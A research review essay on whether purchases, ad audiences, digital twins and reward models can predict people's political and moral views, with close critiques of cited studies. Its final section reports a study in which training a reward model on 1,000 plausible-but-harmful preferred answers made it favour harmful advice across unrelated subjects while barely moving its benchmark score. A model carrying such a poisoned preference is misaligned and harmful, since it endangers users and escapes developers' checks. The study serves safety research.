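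Hersh's example is boat ownership, which correlates with being a Republican. But if a campaign knows that someone is a 55-year-old white man in a wealthy, Republican-leaning seaside enclave, it already expects him to be a Republican, and knowing about the boat adds nothing. For example, a hypothetical county has 10,000 voters, half from each party, and 2,000 of them live by the sea.

| | Voters | Republican |
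|---|---|---|
| Seaside, owns a boat | 400 | 82% |
| Seaside, no boat | 1,600 | 79.5% |
| Inland, owns a boat | 160 | 45% |
| Inland, no boat | 7,840 | 42.4% |

Across the county, 71% of boat owners are Republicans, compared with 49% of everyone else. A campaign that knew only who owned a boat could guess party correctly for 52.4% of voters. If it knew only where people lived, it would guess Republican by the sea and Democrat inland, and be right 62% of the time. Knowing about boats as well would not change any of these guesses, because in each area most owners and most non-owners belong to the same party. Most of the correlation between boats and party comes from where boat owners live.

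The rarity of boat ownership also limits how much it can improve predictions. If 70% of the inland boat owners were Republicans, with the party totals unchanged, knowing that an inland voter owned a boat would help predict that voter's party, but the campaign would gain only 64 correct guesses out of 10,000.

The same thing probably happens with many purchases, since they reveal a lot about the buyer. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025) is one of several studies that infer customers' demographics from what they buy. Bertrand and Kamenica, who did not control for demographics, found that in the early years of their data, not using tampons was a strong sign of being conservative, even among women. Age is a likely explanation, though they didn't test it.

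Hersh also gave reasons why online data might do better. The commercial records that campaigns bought were often wrong or out of date and missing for much of the population, whereas Facebook's data had wide coverage and was mostly accurate. Facebook also asked users directly whether they were liberal or conservative, which would help most in states that do not register voters by party. That last advantage comes from asking people about their politics, not from data on their tastes.

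There is evidence that online records can reveal things about people that demographics don't, at least about their income. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) found that Likes and status updates explained a further 6–16% of the variation in income beyond what a range of social and demographic facts explained.

*Consuming Values* (Conway and Boxell, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on purchases and politics. It uses data from a payment card company that covers about a fifth of US consumption. More than 30 million cardholders had donated to causes that take a clear side in disputes such as gun control and gay rights. Conway and Boxell sorted these causes into two camps and trained a model to predict a donor's camp from some demographic data and whether the donor had ever bought anything from each of 1,000 merchants. They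 then tested the model on donors who were not in the training data.

With all the data included, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two camps) was 82.4%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Purchases alone gave 81.7%. Data about the person's home county, including how it voted, gave 66.0%, and demographics from credit reports gave 52.5%. In this study, adding demographics to purchases raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

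This looks like the reverse of Hersh's finding, but the demographic data in the two studies differed greatly in detail. Hersh's campaigns knew each voter's own age, race and, in many states, party registration, while Conway and Boxell mostly had data about the person's county. They do not report how much card purchases would add to a voter file that already lists party, which is what a campaign would need to know.

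The purchase data also included some political acts. The researchers removed the donations they had used to assign people to camps, but media subscriptions and gifts to other politically aligned organisations were among the most influential predictors. They could check the model only on donors, who have stronger or at least more visible commitments than most people. When they applied it to everyone else, they trusted its ranking of people more than its probabilities.

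A long record of purchases can probably reveal the politics of someone about whom little else is known, especially if that person is politically active. But Hersh's evidence suggests that such a record adds little for an organisation that already has good public records. His data are more than a decade old, though, and no newer study seems to have repeated his comparison with card data.

### From a party to a policy

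Even a model that could guess everyone's party would be much less accurate at guessing their views on a particular question. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats support a policy, in a population split evenly between them. Someone who knew only each voter's party could guess their view of the policy correctly 60% of the time. A model that is right about party 80% of the time, with no other information, would guess correctly 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4).

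How much liberals and conservatives differ depends heavily on the subject. In Bertrand and Kamenica's data for 2016, answers about marriage, sex and abortion identified a person's ideology 75.2% of the time, but answers about civil liberties did so only 57.7% of the time. For two groups of equal size, the best possible accuracy is ½ + d/2, where d is the largest gap between the groups in how often they give any particular set of answers. An accuracy of 57.7% implies a d of about 0.15. If the model found every pattern, liberals and conservatives differed by at most 15 percentage points on any one of the civil liberties questions. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because a model trained on so few people will miss some patterns. Even so, correctly guessing that someone is a conservative would reveal little about their views on free speech.

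In the campaign models Hersh studied, predictions that a voter was black or Hispanic were wrong 25–30% of the time, even though race is stable and correlates with names and addresses. He expected models of issue positions to be much less accurate, because opinions change more and are less closely linked to demographics and Facebook Likes. This was an informed judgment, and he gave no error rates for issues.

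Conway and Boxell's method shows how easily such work can overlook people's views on particular issues. They studied 116 public stances by companies and would have liked to estimate each person's view of each one. That would have taken 116 times as much computing, so they used the same two camps for every stance. They justify this by noting that Americans' views on different issues are increasingly correlated, but acknowledge that people's true alignment probably varies from one stance to another. They also left out the 0.7% of potential donors who had given to both camps, the clearest cases of people whose views did not fit a two-camp division.

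None of these studies tested whether shopping habits or party predict moral choices, such as which patient someone would give a kidney to or whether they think a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger. Knowing someone's party might help a little in predicting these choices, but it doesn't show how much weight they give to the patient's age or the number of pedestrians.

### When the meaning of a purchase changes

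The link between a brand and a party can also change after a model has learned it. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2023), in *Polarized America*, tracked Americans' brand preferences from 2016 to 2018, before and after Donald Trump's election. Their main data covered 176,386 Twitter users who followed either the Democratic or the Republican Party's account throughout. They scored each brand by the party its followers leaned towards, and kept that score fixed so that any change had to come from people following different brands.

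In the two years after the election, the average Democrat started following about five Democratic-leaning brands and two Republican-leaning ones, while the average Republican started following nearly three of each. Sales records from 27,502 stores and a representative survey of brand preferences showed shifts in the same direction, though the store analysis inferred customers' politics from how their county voted. Schoenmueller and colleagues suggest that liberals were reacting to a threat to their political identity.

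The average changes were small. In the survey, the brands that Democrats said they were likely to buy became more Democratic by about a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale, relative to the brands Republicans chose. A shift that small would hardly affect a model's predictions. The changes were larger for some brands that took a political stand. Patagonia's followers became noticeably more Democratic after the company attacked Trump in December 2017, and Boeing's became less Democratic after it supported him in a tweet. Brands choose when to speak, so their statements may not have caused these shifts.

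Conway and Boxell come closer to measuring how a company's public stance affects who buys from it. For each company that took a stance, they used spending at thousands of other firms to estimate what its sales would have been without it. After a stance that about a quarter of consumers had heard of, donors who agreed with it spent 19% more at the company over the following month, and donors who disagreed spent 12% less. The gap had narrowed but not closed a year later. Few stances were that well known, and half were known to about 3% of consumers or fewer. Still, after a well-known stance, buying from that company is better evidence of a person's politics than it was in training data collected before the stance.

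*Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) uses Twitter-based scores from Schoenmueller and colleagues to represent the politics of the customers of about 137 companies. Each company has a single score for all years, so the scores do not reflect any change in its customers' politics over time.

Steady accuracy over time can hide changes in which habits predict politics. Bertrand and Kamenica could predict ideology from shopping about equally well in every year from 1994 to 2009, but they trained a new model each year with new political labels. In 2001, the television programmes that best separated liberals from conservatives included college football, the Academy Awards and *Will & Grace*. In 2009, the top three were all on Fox News, partly because the survey had just begun to ask about cable shows. A model trained in 2001 and never updated could not have used those shows, and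 its owners would have had to ask people about their politics again to find out how much accuracy it had lost.

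## Can language models given consumer data or personal profiles predict political opinions?

The models that guessed people's politics from their shopping or their Facebook Likes all learned from people whose politics the researchers already knew. A language model can try to answer political survey questions without such examples, because the text it was trained on contains a lot about who believes what. Some researchers have tried to improve its answers by training it further on records of what groups of people do. Others give it a long profile of one person and ask it to answer as that person would.

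### From advertisements to opinion surveys

*ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) seems to have come closest to testing whether a model trained on consumer data can predict political opinions. The researchers, most of them at the software company Adobe, reasoned that because people's actions tend to match their opinions, a model that learns which groups respond to which advertisements should also learn something about what those groups think.

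They downloaded 1,474,367 advertisements by 122,636 advertisers from the Ad Library, a public archive of advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other platforms. Each record included the advertisement's text, the dates it ran, how much the advertiser spent, how many times it appeared on a screen (its impressions), and a breakdown of its audience by state, age and gender.

Large states receive more of almost every advertisement, so the researchers adjusted each audience for the size of each group in the 2020 census. For example, California accounted for 16% of impressions of an advertisement for Adobe's design software and has about 12% of the population, so it received about 1.3 times its share. A state with 1% of the population and 2% of the impressions would rank higher, with twice its share. The researchers treated these rankings as a measure of each group's interest.

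From the records they built over 50 million training examples, called ALPHA50M, which set the model four kinds of task:

- Write an advertisement for a given audience, such as people aged 25–34.
- Predict the gender, age group or state with which a given advertisement did best.
- Rewrite an advertisement that did well with one group so that it suits another.
- Rewrite a weaker advertisement as a similar but stronger one from the same advertiser.

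The researchers trained four of Meta's Llama chat models on these tasks, then tested them zero-shot on opinion surveys. The largest test, OpinionQA-XL, has 14,554 questions from 119 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation.

A model's score on each question depends on how close its probabilities are to the public's answers. If 70% of Americans say yes and the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, it scores 90 out of 100. High scores are easy to get, since a model that always split its probability evenly between yes and no would score 80 on the same question.

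The table shows scores before and after training on advertisements, and gains calculated from the paper's results. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The last column shows the gain when the researchers asked the model to answer as a member of a group, such as conservatives.

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain | Gain when answering as a group |
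|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 | 83.61 | 85.15 | 1.54 | 2.86 |
| Llama 3, 8 | 83.93 | 85.16 | 1.23 | not reported |
| Llama 2, 13 | 81.18 | 85.76 | 4.58 | 2.43 |
| Llama 2, 70 | 85.08 | 86.65 | 1.57 | 0.83 |

The paper's text gives the first gain as 2.25, but that is the gain on OpinionQA, an older set of 1,498 questions.

All four models improved with training, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The smallest model scored slightly higher after training than the largest did before training. The gains were modest, closing 8% to 24% of the gap between each model's original score and a perfect one.

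### Did the models learn what each group thinks?

Chat models may be a weak baseline. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites earlier work in which chat models predicted opinions far worse than base models, the versions that exist before developers train them to be helpful assistants. It also notes that this training can narrow the range of opinions a model expresses. But that doesn't explain the gains here, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the base versions of two models, and both scored slightly lower than their chat versions.

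A more serious possibility is that further training on almost any new text would have widened the range of answers again. After training on only 50,000 examples of a single kind of task, roughly a thousandth of the data, the 13-billion-parameter model reached 84.82, achieving about four fifths of its full gain. The main comparison has no control for this, such as a model trained on the same advertisements with the audiences shuffled at random. If such a model improved just as much, the audiences could not be the reason for the gain.

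The training data also included ordinary chatbot conversations and a second behavioural dataset. The conversations alone probably don't explain the gains, because Vicuna, a version of Llama that other developers trained on similar conversations, scored lower than the chat models.

*Align Via Actions*, an earlier version of the paper by Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, compares a model trained on data from all four regions of the United States with one trained on the same number of examples but none from the West. Leaving out the West lowered the score for western opinions by 4.6 points, but it also lowered the scores for the Northeast by 4.5 points and the South by 4.9. If the advertisements had mainly taught the model what people in each region think, the score for the West should have fallen the most.

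The models also beat the original Llama models by 0.24 to 1.75 points on surveys from March to August 2023. Llama's original training text ended before then, so the models are unlikely to have simply memorised the results. However, the researchers held back only advertisements published after June 2023 for testing, so the training data could include several months of newer material that the original Llama models lacked.

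### Who decides who sees an advertisement?

People's interests only partly determine an advertisement's audience. The advertiser chooses which ages, genders and places to target, and Meta's delivery system then selects among the people who qualify. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that targeting affects delivery, but their census adjustment corrects only for the size of each group. If a furniture shop advertises only in Ohio, Ohio will rank first for that advertisement even if everyone there ignores it. The adjustment also can't correct for differences in how much time groups spend on Facebook.

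The paper describes its data as engagement, but the archive's audience figures don't record reactions. According to Meta's developer documentation page *Archived Ad*, they break down the accounts an advertisement reached by region, age and gender. In the earlier version's list of training tasks, the variable behind "engagement" is the number of impressions, which counts how many times the advertisement appeared, whether or not anyone clicked on it or bought anything.

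A model trained on these figures therefore learns largely what advertisers and Meta expect each group to respond to. Those expectations may be quite accurate, since advertisers waste money when they are wrong and Meta can see who clicks. But they don't directly record people's choices. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on such choices, using the share of people who clicked on each advertisement. The archive doesn't publish click rates.

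### How much of the training data was already political?

Meta's documentation shows that the archive publishes spending, impressions and breakdowns by state, age and gender only for advertisements about social issues, elections or politics. Other advertisements appear in search results only if they reached someone in the European Union, according to Meta's *Ad Library API*. These pages describe the current archive, but Meta's *Increasing Transparency Around US 2020 Elections Ads* (2021) lists the same kinds of information for the same category.

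So the advertiser or Meta had probably classed most of the American advertisements in ALPHA50M as political or issue-related. The examples that Bhattacharyya and colleagues print in the earlier version fit this. Goldman Sachs's advertisement for investment in Black women did best in Maryland, Louisiana and Alabama, which all have large Black populations. Nissan offers to match donations to national parks, and DoorDash, a food delivery company, promises a donated meal with each order. The charity Polaris asks people to help end human trafficking.

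The dataset may include some ordinary advertising. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* explains that automated systems or users can flag an advertisement that lacks the required disclaimer, and Meta adds it to the archive if it finds a violation. Mistakes in that process could explain why the archive had audience figures for a design software advertisement. Even so, the dataset is a poor sample of the purely commercial advertising people see.

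This makes the result much weaker evidence of transfer from consumer choices. If an advertisement about climate change reaches mostly people in Oregon, a model that uses this to predict Oregonians' views on renewable energy is generalizing from one political subject to another. The researchers found that only 28.25% of the survey topics overlapped with the advertisements, and the 13-billion-parameter model also did well on subjects such as religion and online dating. But Americans' views on different issues are correlated, so learning which groups care about the climate could help a model predict their views on religion.

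A cleaner test may be possible in Europe. For advertisements on any subject in the European Union and the United Kingdom, the archive publishes the audience's age, gender and country, along with the ages, genders and places the advertiser targeted. Researchers could remove the political advertisements, train a model on the rest, and compare its predictions with European opinion surveys. They could also compare each advertisement's actual audience with its targeted one. The data would still show what people saw rather than what they chose.

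### Groups that resemble each other

Before training any model, the researchers checked whether groups with similar advertising audiences also have similar opinions. They ranked the states by adjusted audience for each advertisement and counted two states as similar if their ranks tended to rise and fall together. They then measured how similarly the groups answered Pew surveys. The two kinds of similarity correlated at 0.87 for regions and 0.65 for groups defined by age and gender, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

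The regional figure of 0.87 may be based on very little data. The earlier version, which reported 0.83, shows opinions for only four regions, which make six pairs. If the 0.87 comes from six pairs, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.99.

Even a perfect correlation between groups would be little help in predicting one person's opinion. Imagine five regions of equal size, where 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% of people buy hunting gear. In each region, the share of people who oppose a new gun law equals the share who buy gear, but buyers and non-buyers are equally likely to oppose it. The correlation between buying gear and opposing the law is then 1 across regions but only 0.02 across individuals, because 51% of all buyers oppose the law, compared with 49% of non-buyers.

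Real hunters probably differ from their neighbours on gun laws, but group figures can't show by how much. ALPHA's tests have the same limit, since they compare a model's probabilities with the answers of the whole public or of a group. A model could match conservatives' answers perfectly while being unable to predict which conservatives disagree with the rest. That might be enough to estimate how a region would react to a policy, but not to predict a particular resident's vote.

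### Predicting one person with a digital twin

A digital twin is a language model given one person's past answers and asked to answer new questions as that person. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built and tested such twins in *Twin-2K-500*. They surveyed 2,058 Americans in four sessions that took each person nearly two and a half hours in total. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and risk, and whether the person would buy each of 40 products at a given price. The researchers put most of a person's answers into a language model's prompt and had it answer the remaining questions.

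The twins answered the held-out questions with an accuracy of 71.72%. When people answered the same questions again a few weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.72%. The twins therefore reached 88% of people's own consistency, which is the figure later papers tend to quote. But random answers had an accuracy of 59.17%, so the twins covered 56% of the distance between random answers and people's own consistency.

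The twins did badly on one political question. About 45% of participants supported increasing deportations, but 74.1% of their twins opposed it, even though each twin's profile listed the person's party and ideology.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a much harder test. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects including politics, news, privacy and luxury goods, and 1,784 took part. They registered their plans in advance and compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article. Each twin was based on that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

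They also tested one model given only 14 demographic facts about each person and another given no information about the person.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the error is one sixth of the range and the accuracy is 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

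Hundreds of extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy and raised the correlation only to 0.197. If answers followed bell curves, that correlation would mean the twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 55% for models given only demographic facts.

The demographic facts included political party and ideology, so they were a strong baseline for political questions. The result resembles Hersh's finding that campaigns learned little about voters from product preferences once they knew the basics. But these profiles mostly added information about personality and reasoning, so the result doesn't show how much a shopping history would add.

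Correlations were lower in politics than in other domains. The twins' answers also leaned in particular directions. For instance, they showed more willingness than their human counterparts' answers to pay taxes for better healthcare, and more support for regulating fees and surcharges. A lean that shifted every twin's answer by the same amount would reduce accuracy but leave the correlation unchanged. The low correlations therefore suggest that the twins also predicted differences between people poorly on political questions.

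Part of the reason may be that the twins were too similar to one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no information about the person than to the person's own. They were also more accurate for political moderates than for people with stronger views. The researchers tried several newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232.

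### How can correlation rise while accuracy stays flat?

Peng and colleagues explain the difference between the two measures using an example of two people with similar demographics. Both rate how much they feel a lack of control on a scale from 1 to 7, and one answers 2 while the other answers 4.

| | Person's answer | Model with demographics | Twin with full profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 | 3 | 3 |
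| Second person | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Average error | | 1 | 1 |

The model with demographics predicts the same answer for both people, halfway between their real ones. The twin correctly predicts a higher answer for the second person than for the first, but both predictions are one point too high. Both models have an accuracy of 0.833, though only the twin's predictions differ between the two people. The result was similar for the real question about control, where the full profile raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

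A model can score well on accuracy by guessing near the middle, because most people's answers aren't far from it. A model that follows individual differences ranks people correctly more often, but its accuracy doesn't improve if its answers are all too high or if it exaggerates the differences.

The right measure depends on the use. A campaign that has time to call a thousand voters needs a high correlation to identify the most sympathetic ones, and it doesn't matter if the predicted answers are all a point too high. That error would be too large for someone trying to find out whether most people support a policy. On average, the twins' mean answer to a question was 0.35 standard deviations from the human mean, which the researchers calculate is roughly the error to expect from a survey of ten people.

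### Why do other studies report better results?

The twins performed similarly in *Twin-2K-500* and the later study, with accuracy 12.6 percentage points above random answers in the first and 11.9 in the second. *Twin-2K-500* looks much more encouraging because it divided accuracy by the consistency of people's own answers, which turned 72% into 88%, and had no comparison with demographics alone. It also tested the twins on well-known experiments that may have been in the language model's training text. Peng and colleagues found signs of this. A default option strongly affected their twins' choices in a classic version of an experiment, as it does people's, but not in a new version.

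J. S. Park and colleagues reported a larger benefit from personal information in an interview study, summarised by Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) in *Synthetic Personalities*. They gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it predict their answers to the General Social Survey, which Bertrand and Kamenica also used. Measured relative to how consistently people gave their own answers, the model's accuracy was 0.83 with the interview and 0.74 with demographics alone. This is the best evidence here that a detailed profile can help predict someone's social and political views. However, Peng and colleagues caution that the result is hard to judge without knowing how much the interviews had already covered the survey's subjects.

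Park and colleagues also report a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across each person's answers to different questions, while Peng and colleagues calculated it across different people's answers to each question. Suppose the average American rates three policies at 6, 4 and 2 out of 7. If a model gave every twin those ratings, its answers would correlate perfectly with those of a person who answered 7, 4 and 1, and fairly well with those of many others. The correlation would reflect how popular each policy is on average, even though the model predicted no differences between people.

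Kinzinger and Hartmann themselves got a correlation of up to 0.590 by the stricter method, using data from a long-running German household survey. The model that reached 0.590 did so with the full profile. With basic demographics, its correlation was 0.299. The full profile also raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 76.7%, though another model reached 78.8%. If answers followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.590 would mean that twins put two people in the right order about 70% of the time.

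Their test was easier in one respect, because the researchers split one pool of questions at random, using 728 to build the twins and 183 to test them, so both sets covered the same subjects. Many questions were about work, housing, income or migration, where one answer can narrow down another, as someone's job does with their income. Only about seven of the 183 test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality, so the high correlation is little evidence of how well the twins predict political opinions. Peng and colleagues instead tested people on new studies, which is closer to what a developer would face when moving a model from one domain to another.

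Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that companies could build similar twins from data they already hold, such as customer records and loyalty programmes. But the German data consists of people's answers to questions, and a list of purchases doesn't include the person's own account of their life and views. None of these twin studies tested whether a model could predict someone's politics from their purchases alone.

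*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had them complete a personality questionnaire as those people. The answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and adding more text did not reliably help. The models did best with people whose personality scores were near the middle and often failed with those at the extremes. Political opinions might be easier to predict for people who post about politics, but those people have already stated their views.

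## How well do reward models judge subjects they were not trained on?

Unlike a digital twin, which answers as one person, a reward model scores answers by how much people in general would prefer them. It has to do this for every subject users bring to a chatbot, including many that were absent from its training comparisons. Researchers have tested preference models on many kinds of unfamiliar material, some very similar to the training data and some very different, but only a few of these tests involve politics.

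### From short videos to books and restaurants

In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied only consumer choices. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on records from a Chinese short-video platform. Given text descriptions of 150 videos and one person's reactions to them, the model learned to predict whether that person would like, share, favourite, dislike or comment on the next video. The researchers then tested it on English-language Amazon reviews of books and films and Google reviews of New York businesses, where it had to predict how many stars a person would give.

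| Model | Books | Films | Local businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on video reactions | 32.9% | 34.5% | 29.2% |
| Same starting model, with special prompts instead of training | 24.6% | 27.3% | 22.5% |
| Much larger untrained model (235 billion parameters) | 24.9% | 27.5% | 22.7% |

Picking one of the five ratings at random would be right 20% of the time, so training on the videos more than doubled the model's margin over chance on books. Predicting the exact rating is also a strict test. On films, the model's predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones, which suggests that many of its wrong answers were off by only one star.

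However, the model worked out each person's tastes from their earlier reviews, which were included in its prompt, rather than carrying those tastes over from videos to books. It had learned from the videos how to infer a person's tastes from a record of their reactions. That skill might well be useful for political choices too, but only for someone whose past political choices could be included in the prompt. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to the domains they tested.

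### From one set of chatbot answers to another

The zero-shot tests by Le and colleagues look easier because the source and target data are both comparisons between chatbot answers. The researchers used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For comparison, they trained large reward models on each dataset's own labels. The tables give the accuracy of the version based on Meta's Llama, where random guessing would score 50%.

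| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
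| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

A model trained on HelpSteer3 chose correctly in 61.0% of the Anthropic Helpful pairs, compared with 72.6% for a model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. That is a large gap for two datasets that are both supposed to measure helpfulness. Transfer can also be good in one direction and poor in the other. The model trained on RAIL scored 7 points higher on the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the PKU-SafeRLHF model scored 10 points lower than the RAIL model on the RAIL pairs.

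Le and colleagues found that training on the wrong dataset lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points across all the pairs and both model families. Splitting their figures by category gives an average drop of 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. One possible reason is that labellers agree more about which of two answers is safer than about which is more helpful. The helpfulness datasets also differ in more obvious ways. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4 rather than from people.

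The paper's main experiment adds a handicap. The large model never sees the real labels. A small model learns from them, then labels new pairs for the large model to learn from. This imitates a situation in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Le and colleagues measure success in three ways:

- The source gain is the large model's accuracy on the source dataset minus the small model's.
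- The target gain is the same difference on a dataset that neither model trained on.
- The net transfer score is the target gain minus any accuracy the large model lost on the source, relative to the small one.

Here is how those measures work out for models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful.

| Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Source gain | Target gain | Net transfer |
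|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 74.0% | 53.0% | | | |
| Large model, plain training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Large model, SEAM | 58.4% | 62.9% | −15.7 | 10.0 | −5.7 |
| Large model, anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 3.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

SEAM is an earlier method in which the large model writes out reasons and the small model uses them to choose a label. It had the best target accuracy here, but it lost or never learned much of what was in HelpSteer3, which lowers its net score.

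Anchoring is the researchers' own method. As a language model processes an answer, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Le and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and penalise the reward model when its hidden states in the final layer move away from the copy's:

L = L_preference + λ × (average squared difference between hidden states)

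The first term is the ordinary preference loss, with the small model's probabilities in place of real choices. The penalty's strength, λ, worked best at 0.0001. Larger values made it harder for the model to learn the source preferences.

In this example, anchoring raised target accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2%, which fits the researchers' idea that narrow training can damage what a language model already knows. But 61.2% is about what the large model reached with HelpSteer3's real labels (61.0%), and well below the 72.6% of a model trained on the target. On average, too, the small model's labels lowered target accuracy by 1.15 points with plain training and 0.23 with anchoring, while the remaining 5.2 points of loss came from the mismatch between datasets. With Qwen, the other family of models, anchoring lowered target accuracy on this same pair from 59.4% to 56.8%.

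None of the six datasets is about politics. Deciding which answer does less harm is a kind of moral judgment, so the fairly good transfer between the harmlessness datasets is mildly encouraging. But the judgment is about what a chatbot should say, which is a small part of morality and one on which the labellers may largely agree.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested language models tuned on preference data. They had another model, GPT-5-nano, compare each tuned model's output with a human-written one, and counted how often it chose the tuned model's output. This win rate does not measure how accurately a reward model ranks pairs.

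The first test used people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts for training and measured how well they transferred to summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. A Llama model tuned only on the Reddit data won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit and 58.1% on news. Most of this gap of about 32 points existed before tuning, so it overstates how poorly the preferences transferred.

| Stage of training | Wins on Reddit | Wins on news |
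|---|---|---|
| Before any tuning | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| After imitating Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| After also learning from Reddit preferences | 89.9% | 58.1% |

The preference stage added 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, so nearly three quarters of the improvement carried over. The gap between the two columns reflects the difficulty of beating the human-written news summaries at least as much as it reflects the preferences.

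The second test moved from engineering questions on Reddit to cooking questions and found almost no gap. Karouzos and colleagues first attributed this to helpfulness being much the same everywhere. They then read the answers and found that a model tuned on engineering preferences, when asked why one puts vegetables under a roasting turkey, explained at length how the vegetables stop the fat from smoking and catching fire. The judge gave credit for such answers because they were logical. When the researchers told the judge to mark down answers that did not suit a cooking forum, the model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. The untuned model had won about 61% under the original judge, so training on engineers' preferences may not have improved the answers to cooking questions at all.

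The effect is small, but the underlying problem is general. A judge that has no information about the target's criteria can't detect that they have changed. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with political questions by having a language model decide which answer is better without ever asking the people concerned.

A third test measured transfer from cybercrime to violence. After training with a reward model that had learned from cybercrime examples, Llama gave safe answers to 39.5% of requests about violence. This is weak evidence about transfer because Llama gave safe answers to only 43.9% of requests about cybercrime itself, so it had learned little that could transfer.

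The most effective remedy in the study was to train on preferences from the target domain. For each news article, the researchers had a larger model write a summary and labelled it as preferred over the original summary. Tuning on these pairs raised the win rate on news to 78.5%. Synthetic pairs about Reddit posts, made in the same way, gave only 62.9%, so the subject of the pairs mattered more than the skill of the larger model. A tenth of the news pairs worked nearly as well as all of them. However, the resulting summaries were repetitive, with about 10% following a single template that opens with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of those written by people.

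The studies above used news only as material to summarise, but *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions of which news stories people click on. Its system reads a record of someone's choices and writes a description of what the person likes, which a second model uses to predict new choices between two options. Descriptions based on choices between chatbot answers predicted news clicks correctly 74.9% of the time, while descriptions based on news clicks predicted choices between chatbot answers correctly 51.1% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

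The first figure isn't zero-shot, because the system's training data included news clicks. It also comes from a simulation the researchers built from existing datasets. The second figure is more informative, because the system had trained on both kinds of choice and still could not generalize from one to the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that a click carries too little information about what someone wants from an answer. If that is right, it is another reason to doubt that clicks can reveal people's considered views.

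### A harmful criterion that spread

Poor transfer is not the only danger. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took a strong open reward model, already trained on 26 million comparisons, and trained it a little more on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions. In each pair, the "preferred" answer was plausible but harmful. In one example, a parent asks about a two-year-old who has just had a first seizure with a fever. The sound answer says that a medical professional must see her today, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush. The researchers trained a second version on 1,000 pairs of financial advice built in the same way, and a third, the control, to favour the politer of two sound medical answers.

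The researchers then tested all three on about 100 new pairs for each of eight subjects. The original model had scored the sound answer higher in every pair. The table shows how often the retrained models scored the harmful answer higher.

| Subject of the question | Politeness control | After medical training | After financial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Financial | 3% | 83% | 100% |
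| Legal | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Home safety | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Sports | 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Career | 9% | 86% | 98% |
| Technology and security | 6% | 86% | 98% |
| Relationships | 2% | 55% | 90% |

On subjects missing from its training, the medical version preferred the harmful response in 86% of pairs on average, and the financial version did so in 97%. A developer might not notice, because the two versions lost only about 5 points on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, and still beat another unmodified model by the same developers.

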